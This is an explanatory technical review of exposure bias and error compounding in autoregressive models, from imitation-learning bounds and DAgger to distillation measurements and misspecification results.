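The main opposing study is *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2019, revised 2021). They reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better when continuing a human-written prefix than when continuing its own. They deliberately used plain sampling because rules such as top-k make the model's prefixes cleaner and could hide the problem.

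The first test was informal and used a transformer trained on WikiText-103. The model continued prefixes of about 100 tokens that were human-written, written by the model, human-written with the words shuffled, or completely random. Continuations of the first two kinds showed no clear difference in quality. Even after a string of random words ending in "flagship looks person", the model produced recognisable news prose about an official who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

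Their first measurement compares the quality of 20-token continuations. They scored the continuations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and with several similar metrics. They then divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes. The ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with little or no upward trend. Shuffling the human prefixes raised the BLEU ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the test can detect damaged prefixes. But it is not very sensitive, because even shuffling the whole prefix lowered the score by at most a tenth.

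The second measurement is closer to that of Arora et al. He et al. needed a known true distribution, so they treated one trained transformer as the truth, generated a training set from it, and trained a smaller transformer on that set. They could then compute the distance between the true and learned next-token distributions after any prefix. The average distance after the learned model's own prefixes was 1.001 to 1.010 times the distance after prefixes from the true model by total variation, and 1.011 to 1.027 times by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the KL. Neither ratio rose with prefix length. Shuffled prefixes gave a Jensen–Shannon ratio of about 1.88, so the learned model's own prefixes increased the divergence by roughly 1–3% as much as shuffling did.

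They then had the model generate text for a while after a shuffled prefix before scoring its output. The remaining loss shrank as the model generated more text. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from building up. It is recovery in a limited sense, because the BLEU test does not measure whether a continuation fits its prefix. A model counts as having recovered even if it drops the garbled topic and starts a fluent sentence about something else.

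Human raters, who also judged consistency with the prefix, found somewhat more harm. On a scale from 0 to 5, continuations of human prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on quality (about 1%) and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher on consistency (about 3%). The consistency gap is partly unavoidable, because it is hard for a text to be consistent with a prefix that makes little sense. Neither gap clearly grew with length.

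### Why the verdicts differ

He and colleagues' second ratio has the same structure as excess accumulated error. If error after the model's own prefixes is 1.02 times the error after true prefixes at every position, the excess is 2% at every length. So adding up errors over a text cannot explain why one group found an excess of about 2% and the other 39% under the same decoding rule.

Length probably explains much of the difference. He and colleagues mostly used prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with some checks at 80 and 100. If the excess under plain sampling rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it is only about 5% at 60 tokens, not far from what they found. Their experiments are good evidence against rapid accumulation but provide little evidence about slow drift over a long text.

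The choice of distance also matters. KL divergence grows far more than total variation when a model assigns almost no probability to something the expert would write. A few such disagreements after odd prefixes could raise Arora and colleagues' figure and leave the other group's ratios almost unchanged.

The synthetic experiment also removes the problems with the stand-in expert, because the true distribution is known after every prefix, however strange, and the smaller model learned from that same distribution. However, the smaller model was much worse than its target, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text compared with 24. It already made large errors after true prefixes, so a given amount of extra harm looks small relative to those errors.

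He and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a ratio near 1. They construct a model with a ratio of 1.8, which writes "A" first 90% of the time, though the true rate is 50%, and predicts badly after "A" but perfectly after "B". They argue that maximum likelihood is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after "B" was probably trained on more examples of "B", so it should also write "B" more often. The argument is persuasive for short prefixes that recur in the data, but weaker for long prefixes, which almost never recur.

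A model can have a low ratio and still be poor. He and colleagues acknowledge that a program that ignores the prefix and draws each word independently has no exposure bias. They also tested ScratchGAN, a generator trained against a second network that classifies text as real or generated. Most of its ratios were below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own prefixes than after true ones, yet its developers report that it wrote worse text than models trained by maximum likelihood.

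### Measurements in distillation

Most recent measurements in text come from distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's next-token distributions. The teacher, whose probabilities are available after any prefix, can replace the unknown human writer in the formula. The result measures how well the student imitates the teacher, whether or not the teacher writes well.

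*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured excess error in models that answer questions about images. The teachers had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the students 0.5 to 1.7 billion, all built on the Qwen2 and Qwen3 language models. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30% for both ordinary fine-tuning and standard distillation. At a constant percentage, total error grows in proportion to length, but faster than it does after true prefixes. The result supports the claim that a model performs worse after its own prefixes, but not that this effect keeps growing with length. A method that also trains the student on what follows tokens it has sampled itself kept the excess between −10% and 10%.

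Excess error can fall even when the student never trains on its own output. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) used only fixed texts and matched the student's intermediate layers to the teacher's, as well as its final predictions. This gave lower excess error than standard distillation. For a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student, the average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 17.2 to 21.1, close to the 21.3 of MiniLLM, which does train on the student's own text. Standard distillation and DistillLens trained students on the same kind of prefix, so the improvement must come from better generalisation to unfamiliar prefixes.

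A percentage can also fall because the student fits its training data worse, which makes the denominator larger. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the student's error after the teacher's prefixes from its error in use. The remainder is the error due to the change of prefixes. Students trained on single tokens (hard labels) fitted the teacher less well than students trained on its full distributions, but their remainder was smaller by enough to make up for it.

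Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to models that write long chains of reasoning. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes excess error by comparing the teacher's and student's reasoning on the same question. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic worst case for such students and treats it as proof of exposure bias, but a worst case only limits how large the effect can be.

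### Speech and trading data

The largest effects appear outside text. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to turn noisy recordings into clean ones. The models represent sound as tokens and predict the clean tokens in order. To measure intelligibility, the researchers automatically transcribed the output and the true clean recording and computed the percentage of words that differed. They did this for three ways of turning sound into tokens.

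| Audio tokens | True prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after refinement | No earlier output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

With EnCodec and DAC, errors doubled when the model had to use its own prefixes, and it did worse than a model that ignores earlier output (last column). Refinement, which turns off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training, removed 70% to 85% of the gap. Della Libera and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to EnCodec and DAC using several tokens for each instant of sound. The model predicts these tokens in parallel, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong.

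Part of the gap comes from extra information in the true prefix, not from exposure bias. Each recording has only one correct output, and the true prefix contains clean speech that the noisy input has obscured, so even an ideal predictor would do better with it. The part of the gap that refinement removed is a better guide to the harm done by training only on true prefixes, and it is still large.

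*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with 78.5 million parameters that simulates the stream of orders on a stock exchange. The model writes each order message as 26 tokens, so a rollout of 500 messages has 13,000 tokens, far more than in the text experiments. Divergence from the real continuation grew 3.1-fold over the rollout. This growth fell to 2.3-fold after further training against a critic, a second network that learns to tell generated order streams from real ones.

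This growth does not directly measure exposure bias, because it comes from comparing early positions with late ones rather than true prefixes with generated ones. A model that overestimates every price change by one cent would be off by five dollars after 500 changes, even though its last prediction is as accurate as its first. The tested model also used top-k sampling, so decoding may have contributed to the growth.

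As a control, Bismuth and colleagues gave next-token pre-training the same amount of extra computation as the critic-based training used. The extra pre-training did not measurably improve realism, whereas the critic-based training reduced the distance from real data by about 17%. They conclude that more pre-training cannot replace critic-based training. The control supports this only for small amounts of extra pre-training, since the critic-based training took 12 GPU-hours and the original pre-training took 170.

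None of these studies measures excess error in a frontier language model. Such a model usually has no stronger teacher to supply the true probabilities, and the human distribution is unknown. The rating experiment by He and colleagues needs neither a teacher nor the human distribution, so researchers could repeat it on a current model with prefixes of many thousands of tokens, long enough for slow drift to appear.

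## How errors grow with the length of a sequence

In the text experiments on exposure bias, the extra error grew slowly with length or levelled off, but theory allows much faster growth. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the error of behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. This result still shapes how researchers think about imitation. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis covering both robots and language models, Swamy (2026) warns that errors can compound quadratically when policies are learned entirely offline.

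### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε<sub>h</sub> be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert at step *h*, in the states the expert visits. If ε is the average of these probabilities over the H steps, then ε₁ + … + ε<sub>H</sub> = Hε.

Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events. They visit the same states until they first choose different actions. A first disagreement at step *h* happens in a state that the expert visits, so its probability is at most ε<sub>h</sub>. The probability that they have disagreed by step *h* is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε<sub>h</sub>.

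At each step, the learner can pay at most 1 more than the expert, and only if they have parted. With *J* for the expected total cost, adding up the steps gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_h)\le H\cdot H\varepsilon=H^2\varepsilon$$

The first factor, H, is the most the learner can lose after leaving the expert's path, and the second, Hε, bounds the chance that it ever leaves. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of leaving is at most 0.1 and the loss after leaving is at most 100, so the expected loss relative to the expert is at most 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1.

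A three-state problem reaches the bound exactly. Sokolov (2018) gives it in abstract form in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, but it is easier to picture as a drive. The expert turns left at a junction and then goes straight on for the rest of the trip. A driver who misses the turn ends up in a field, where the expert would turn left. The learner misses the turn on 10% of trips and always goes straight on after the junction. The junction is one of the 100 steps on the expert's route, so the learner's average error rate on that route is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. But when the learner misses the turn, all 100 of its actions are wrong, so it makes an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 errors per trip.

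Errors can also accumulate when the mistakes are spread evenly. In an example from Kääriäinen that Sokolov works through, a program labels the items in a sequence one by one, and the true labels are all the same. The program copies the previous label, except that with probability ε it switches to the other one. If ε is 0.001, the program is wrong 0.1% of the time when it is given the true previous label. When it uses its own previous label instead, one switch makes every later label wrong until the next switch, and it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 labels.

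In very long sequences, this program gets about half the labels wrong, so its mistakes grow only in proportion to length. The quadratic bound is uninformative at these lengths because once H is larger than 1/ε (1,000 steps in this example), H²ε exceeds H, the largest possible number of mistakes.

The bound also depends on how the text is scored. If only the finished text receives a score, between 0 and 1, a learner can lose at most 1, and the same proof gives a bound of Hε. The bound grows quadratically with length only if the learner keeps losing points at every step after a mistake.

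### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

A learner that can ask the expert questions can do better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
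3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation. In step 3, the expert only labels the states and doesn't override the learner's actions, so the data includes the consequences of the learner's mistakes.

The guarantee depends on how much one mistake can cost. Suppose the learner takes a single wrong action and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The recoverability parameter, *u*, is the most that this action can add to the total cost. DAgger then finds a policy with

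$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here ε<sub>N</sub> is the lowest average error that any one policy in the class achieves over all the states collected in *N* rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with H.

The factor *uH* comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time, starting with the first step. Each replacement lets the learner choose one more action before the expert takes over. This adds at most *u* to the total cost, and only if the learner disagrees with the expert in that state. After H replacements, the learner chooses every action, and the total added cost is at most *uH* times the learner's error rate in the states it visits.

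With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, DAgger's bound is 0.1 if *u* is 1 and 0.5 if *u* is 5, ignoring the constant. If *u* is 100, the bound is 10, which is no better than cloning's. In the driving problem, *u* is small because the expert can recover from the field by turning left. If the car had gone over a cliff, more questions to the expert would not help, because the expert could not recover either.

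*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to steer a car in a video game. When trained by ordinary cloning, the program averaged three or four failures per lap, and it kept failing however much data it had. When trained with DAgger on the same number of examples from the teacher, it quickly reached almost no failures. The cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, so overfitting did not cause its failures.

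However, ε<sub>N</sub> can be larger than cloning's ε, because one policy now has to handle the learner's states as well as the expert's. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* explains that either the supervised problem becomes too hard or some policy produced during training imitates the expert well. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). Neural networks do not meet this condition, but DAgger often works with them anyway.

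### What recovery means in text

A language model cannot remove a token, but it can write a correction. Suppose a worked solution contains the line "17 × 6 = 92". A careful writer who takes over can point out that the product is 102 and still reach the right answer, so the mistake adds only a few tokens. If the task allows only a single number as output, one wrong digit reduces the score to zero. Some actions outside the text, such as sending an email, also cannot be undone.

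Recoverability also depends on the expert, and the people who write training text usually remove their mistakes before publishing, so few documents contain a false statement followed by its correction. A model that imitates such documents may continue as if 17 × 6 were 92. Training text with visible corrections, such as a transcript of someone working through a problem, gives the model an expert who recovers better. The self-recovery that He and colleagues observed does not show how well models correct false statements, because fluent text can still build on one.

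If a text has a single score between 0 and 1, *u* is at most 1, and cloning has a bound of Hε. Asking the expert then improves on this bound only if the expert can usually repair a text after a mistake. If the expert could preserve at least 90% of the expected score after any mistake, *u* would be at most 0.1.

*Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* suggests a related reading of the bounds, in which the horizon is how long one mistake can propagate rather than the number of decisions. A misspelt name in a 5,000-word article may affect only the rest of its sentence, but a wrong assumption in the first line of a proof can affect everything after it.

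### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a simpler argument in talks from 2023 onwards, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models diverge exponentially and that nobody can fix this without redesigning them.

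| Error rate per token, *e* | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion rests on two assumptions about *e*.

The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk, whatever came before it. In general, P(correct) is the product of (1 − *e*<sub>h</sub>) over all positions, where *e*<sub>h</sub> is the risk of an error at position *h* if there have been no errors so far. Extra tokens therefore lower the chance of success only if they add risk. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten hard decisions, each with a 5% risk of error, and the other tokens carry negligible risk. The answer is correct about 60% of the time. A 2,000-token answer with the same ten decisions and a longer explanation is also correct about 60% of the time,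 but the formula predicts 37% if it uses the shorter answer's average error rate.

The second assumption is that errors are irreversible. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, but once wrong has a 5% chance per token of correcting itself. Its probability of being on track then settles at 0.05/0.051, or 98%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 37% after 1,000 tokens. The example is generous because it assumes that the rate of correction stays the same, but even fairly slow correction makes the probability level off instead of declining exponentially.

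If *e* counted only errors after which no correct answer is possible, the formula's assumption that errors are irreversible would be true by definition. But such errors are rare in free text, where a writer can nearly always add a correction, so *e* would be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

Measurements of whole tasks support part of the argument, since a given model's success rate does seem to fall roughly exponentially as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time. The best model they tested could complete tasks that take people about 50 minutes, and this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models can complete much longer tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life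 for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work explains the data from that study well.

The trend is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the risk of a fatal error is constant per token, halving it doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, and developers have done this many times without abandoning autoregressive generation. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens in a task that it completes half the time, its risk of a fatal error is only about 0.000014 per token. Agents make visible mistakes, such as running commands that fail, much more often than that, and then repair them.

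### Cloning without a penalty for length

Both the quadratic bound and LeCun's formula take the error rate as given, but a learner's error rate depends on its data. Foster and colleagues asked how well log-loss behaviour cloning performs after training on *n* sequences, assuming that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly (realizability).

The main step fits in a few lines for a finite class Π of candidate policies. Let P be the expert's distribution over whole texts, including the prompts, and Q that of some candidate. For each training text *y*, take the ratio √(Q(*y*)/P(*y*)). By the definition of the squared Hellinger distance, the average of this ratio over the expert's texts is 1 − D<sub>H</sub>²/2. The training texts are independent, so the product of the ratios over all *n* of them has an average of

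$$\left(1-\tfrac12D_H^2(P,Q)\right)^n\le e^{-nD_H^2(P,Q)/2}$$

Maximum likelihood can prefer Q to the expert's own policy only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is no greater than the average. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate beyond a given distance wins is at most |Π| times as large. Setting this chance to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned distribution satisfies

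$$D_H^2(P,\hat Q)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in this result. If the expert is deterministic, the result also bounds the loss of reward. Let *q* be the probability that the learner reproduces the expert's text. Then D<sub>H</sub>² = 2 − 2√*q*, which is at least 1 − *q*, so the probability that the learner deviates anywhere in the text is at most D<sub>H</sub>². If the total reward has range R, the expected loss is at most R · D<sub>H</sub>². Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for sequential decision problems in general.

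The log loss makes this possible because its sum over the tokens is the negative log-probability of the whole text. If a candidate goes wrong somewhere in 5% of texts, each training text has a 5% chance of contradicting it, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000. Older analyses estimated the error at a single step and multiplied it by the number of steps, which counts the same risk many times. The quadratic bound remains true, but the log-loss guarantee limits the chance of ever leaving the expert's path, so it does not require multiplying a per-step error rate by the number of steps.

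A class of models with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has log |Π| of about 11,090. With one million training texts, the chance that the learner deviates from the expert anywhere in a text is at most 2.2%, with 99% confidence, however long the texts are. This bound doesn't limit the number of wrong tokens in each affected text. If the learner makes one wrong choice per affected text when given the expert's prefixes, its average error rate is at most 0.00022 per token for texts of 100 tokens and 0.0000022 for texts of 10,000. If it is wrong at every token of those texts, the rate can be 2.2% at any length, and the quadratic bound then greatly overstates the loss.

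### Shared parameters and the scale of rewards

The bound can still depend on the horizon H through R or |Π|. R is 1 if each text gets a single score between 0 and 1, and H if every token can earn up to 1. If the policy has separate parameters for each step instead of using the same ones throughout, log |Π| is H times as large. For a deterministic expert and a fixed number of training texts, the bound grows with H as follows.

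| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole text | No growth | In proportion to H |
| Up to 1 for each token | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

Transformers use the same parameters at every position, so the first column applies to them. The lower right-hand cell agrees with the results of Rajaraman and colleagues for learners that must learn the expert's action separately for every state and step. They proved that such learners cannot avoid quadratic growth when the transitions are unknown, even if they can query the expert. When the transitions are known, one of their algorithms reduces the growth to H<sup>3/2</sup>.

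Foster and colleagues also proved that, for deterministic experts and shared parameters, querying the expert cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policy class. In the steering experiment, DAgger did beat cloning at every amount of data, but this may be because the program was a linear predictor, which probably could not match a human driver exactly. More demonstrations would not then bring its error rate to zero, and the remaining errors could compound. The horizon-free guarantee therefore depends heavily on realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the expert's policy, and error can again grow with the horizon when this assumption fails.

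The expert behind most text is random, meaning it can continue the same context with different tokens. A token that differs from the expert's is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Counting disagreements no longer works, but the Hellinger bound still holds. The loss on a score between 0 and 1 is at most D<sub>H</sub>, the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. In the example with a million texts, the guarantee weakens from 0.022 to about 0.15, but it still does not depend on length.

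The square root reflects the difficulty of estimating the expert's random choices. If a forecaster opens with "heavy" half the time, a learner that estimates this frequency from 10,000 forecasts will typically be off by 0.005. If only "heavy" forecasts are rewarded, this error changes the expected reward. Foster and colleagues refine the bound by replacing R in the main term with a measure of how much the expert's random choices affect the expected reward. If the forecaster chooses at random between two equally good synonyms, the choice doesn't affect the reward, so the faster rate applies.

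For large models, the theorem is more useful for showing how error depends on length than for predicting the size of the error. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need over 20 billion training texts before a bound based on a simple parameter count ruled out any level of error. Finer measures of complexity can reduce this number.

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of length by cloning trained experts in Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game, while varying the horizon and the number of demonstrations. With the reward suitably scaled, longer horizons did not make the cloned policies fall further behind the experts. They also trained transformers to generate strings of correctly nested brackets, a very simplified form of text. Performance on this task got worse with length, which they attributed to longer strings requiring a more complex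 policy. This is consistent with the theorem, since a more complex policy means a larger effective |Π|, but it also means that length can affect performance even when parameters are shared.

### Longer chains of thought

Models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Work from 2026 examines whether longer chains require more training examples. In its framework, a deterministic rule produces the next token for every prefix, and the last of H tokens is the answer.

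The effect of length on the number of training examples needed depends on whether the learner sees the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies classes of next-token rules with two possible tokens and a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of prefixes on which the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of next tokens. If the training examples include the full chains, the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the chain length H, but if they include only the final answers, it can grow with H at essentially any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class.

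An earlier analysis of full chains included a factor of log H, because *n* chains of H tokens contain *nH* prefixes, and an infinite class can behave in more ways on a larger set of prefixes. Hanneke and colleagues removed this factor, but their bound includes another quantity that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. Li (2026) then found the optimal rate, which is independent of H, using a method that is far too slow to run.

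Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieve the optimal rate for two-token vocabularies with a practical method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and choose each token by majority vote. The chain is correct as long as most predictors are right at each step, so no single predictor has to be right at every step. For chains of 10,000 tokens and 99% confidence, the method needs 21 predictors. This takes 21 times as much computation per token as running one, but they also show how to train a single predictor to replace the 21, using additional prompts without answers.

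Developers normally train one language model, and Li proved that a single predictor that fits all its training chains cannot always avoid the log H factor. But the factor is small. Going from chains of 100 tokens to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

Like LeCun, Altabaa and colleagues count the whole output as wrong if any token is wrong. They find that a fixed number of training chains can keep the total risk below a fixed level at any length H. The risk per token must then fall in proportion to 1/H, whereas LeCun's formula holds it constant. The guarantee covers only chains as long as those in the training data, so a model trained on short chains could still fail in the way LeCun describes when it writes much longer ones. The framework also assumes that each prompt has only one correct chain. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem can have several valid proofs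 and that a more realistic theory would accept all of them.

### Noise from gradient training

All these guarantees assume that training finds the policy that fits the data best. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of examples, so the parameters keep fluctuating even late in training.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that their policies' reward over a full rollout rose and fell sharply from one training update to the next, even though the cloning loss barely changed. They traced the swings to feedback between the policy and its environment. A tiny change in one action leads to a slightly different state, which changes the next action, and in an unstable system the differences keep growing.

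Many standard remedies failed, but replacing the latest parameters with a moving average over recent updates worked. Block, Foster and colleagues saw both the instability and the benefit of averaging in simulated control and in language generation. Averaging leaves the demonstrations and the next-token objective unchanged and needs no access to the expert, so at least some compounding error comes from the optimiser and can be removed this way.

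## When the model cannot represent the data exactly

The horizon-free guarantee for log-loss cloning assumes realizability, meaning that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. No language model does this for human text, and a small student model cannot reproduce everything its teacher does. This mismatch is called misspecification. When it occurs, maximum likelihood can select a poor model from the class even with unlimited data, and the resulting error can grow with the length of the text.

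### A rare prompt that outweighs the common ones

Jiang and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which every answer has H tokens, each 0 or 1. After a common prompt, the expert tosses a fair coin for every token. One prompt in H is of a rare type, and the expert always answers it with H ones. The model uses the same parameter θ, between 0 and 1, for both types. It writes a 1 with probability σ(θ/√H) after a common prompt and σ(θ) after a rare one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

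When H = 10,000, the model at θ = 0 writes a 1 with probability 0.5 after every prompt. This is exactly right for common prompts but wrong for the rare ones, which make up one prompt in 10,000. At θ = 1, the probability rises to 0.731 after a rare prompt, which is closer to the expert's, and to 0.5025 after a common prompt, which is slightly too high.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint KL from common prompts | 0 | 0.125 |
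| Joint KL from rare prompts | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Joint KL, total | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| Total variation distance | 0.0001 | 0.197 |

The joint KL decreases as θ increases from 0 to 1, so with unlimited data maximum likelihood selects θ = 1. The squared Hellinger error at θ = 1 is about 300 times the error at θ = 0.

This happens because log loss adds up over tokens. At θ = 0, each token of a rare text has a log loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the whole text has a log loss of 6,931. Rare prompts make up only 1/10,000 of the data, but they still add 0.693 to the average loss. In general, a type of prompt with probability ϱ can add an amount of order ϱH to the log loss, but at most 2ϱ to the squared Hellinger distance.

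This tradeoff has almost no practical benefit. The model's probability of answering a rare prompt correctly rises from about 10<sup>−3010</sup> to about 10<sup>−1360</sup>, but both are too small for a correct answer ever to be seen. Meanwhile, its answers to common prompts contain 25 extra ones on average, which is half a standard deviation of the number of heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses. If a text scores 1 for having at most 5,012 ones and 0 otherwise, the expert averages about 0.60 on common prompts and the fitted model about 0.40.

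Exposure bias does not cause this. The model's predictions depend only on the prompt, so they are equally good after its own tokens and after the expert's, and the excess accumulated error is exactly zero. Mixing the model's own tokens into the training prefixes would change nothing. The upper limit on θ does not cause it either, since without the limit the likelihood would be highest at about θ = 1.04.

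The harm depends on how rare the rare prompts are. If they made up one prompt in a million, still with 10,000 tokens each, maximum likelihood would give θ ≈ 0.02, and the squared Hellinger error would be only about 0.00003. The harm is serious only if the model fits some type of text badly and the frequency of that text times its length is not small.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a similar case with two candidate models, A and B, and one correct answer to each prompt. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens. A is perfect except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. B is perfect except on a different 23% of prompts, where it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time. Maximum likelihood selects B because its average log loss is 0.05, compared with 0.23 for A, even though B answers 4.6% of prompts incorrectly and A only 0.01%.

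### How close a learner can get to the best model

To measure this kind of failure, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the learned distribution Q̂ with the best one in the class:

$$D_H^2(P,\hat Q)\le C_{apx}\cdot\min_{Q}D_H^2(P,Q)+\varepsilon_n$$

The last term shrinks to zero as the number of training texts, *n*, grows. The approximation factor, C<sub>apx</sub>, is how many times worse than the best model the learner can still be even with unlimited training texts. A horizon-free guarantee under misspecification would need a C<sub>apx</sub> that does not grow with H.

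Such a factor is possible in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues apply the ρ-estimator, a method that the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed for misspecified models. It compares candidates in pairs. For each training text, it takes the ratio *r* of the two probabilities that the candidates give to the whole text, and computes

$$\tau(r)=\frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r}$$

This number lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the rival gives the text a higher probability. The learner sums it over the training set and chooses the candidate whose total against its strongest rival is lowest.

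In the coin example, the log loss gives θ = 1 an average advantage of 0.380 from rare prompts, while common prompts give θ = 0 an advantage of only 0.125. With τ, the rare prompts contribute 0.0001 and the common ones about 0.031, so θ = 0 is strongly favored.

The ρ-estimator works on fixed demonstrations and needs no rollouts, although its comparison of a candidate model with a rival resembles some methods of inverse reinforcement learning. The comparison is impractical to compute for a neural network because it involves products over whole texts and a search over pairs of models.

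For ordinary log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a factor of order H log W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a model's. Their two-candidate example shows that this growth actually occurs. If a model in the class can give zero probability to something the expert does, W is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. One remedy for the dependence on δ that takes little extra computation is to train several models on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to pick among them.

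Distillation allows another repair because the teacher's probabilities are available. The learner can mix a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. Doing this at every token limits the loss on each one, but the losses can still add up over the H tokens of a text, so the factor stays of order H up to logarithms. If the learner instead averages the teacher's and student's probabilities of the whole text, the loss on any text is at most log 2. This gives a constant factor, which a sum of token losses cannot achieve. Rohatgi and colleagues do not know how to optimise this whole-text loss efficiently, even for simple models.

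They also prove a limit for all methods that build the model one position at a time. Such a learner may be given the expert's exact policy up to position *h*, but it must fix its own rule for that position without using what the expert does later. Minimizing any sum of per-token losses works this way when each position has its own parameters. For every such learner, there is an expert on which the factor is of order H. Changing the per-token loss therefore cannot remove the growth in the worst case.

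This limit is weaker evidence of practical harm than the coin example, because the best model in its construction has a squared Hellinger error of only 2<sup>−H</sup>. For 100 tokens that is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, so a learner with a hundred times that error would still be nearly perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

### What a fast algorithm can achieve

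Even if per-token losses lead to a factor of order H and the ρ-estimator is too slow, some other fast algorithm might do better. Researchers have studied this question for autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. These models resemble the last layer of a transformer whose other layers are frozen. Their log loss has no false minima, so gradient methods reliably find the maximum-likelihood fit.

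Rohatgi and colleagues show that even here no fast algorithm can keep the factor below every fixed power of H, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. The problem is to find which input bits determine an odd-or-even answer when some of the answers are wrong. The result holds whatever kind of program the learner returns, but it does not cover learners that can see the expert's probabilities, as in distillation.

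For vocabularies of two tokens, they also developed an algorithm that trades computation for accuracy. It learns blocks of K tokens as single units, which lowers the factor to order H/K. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply as K grows.

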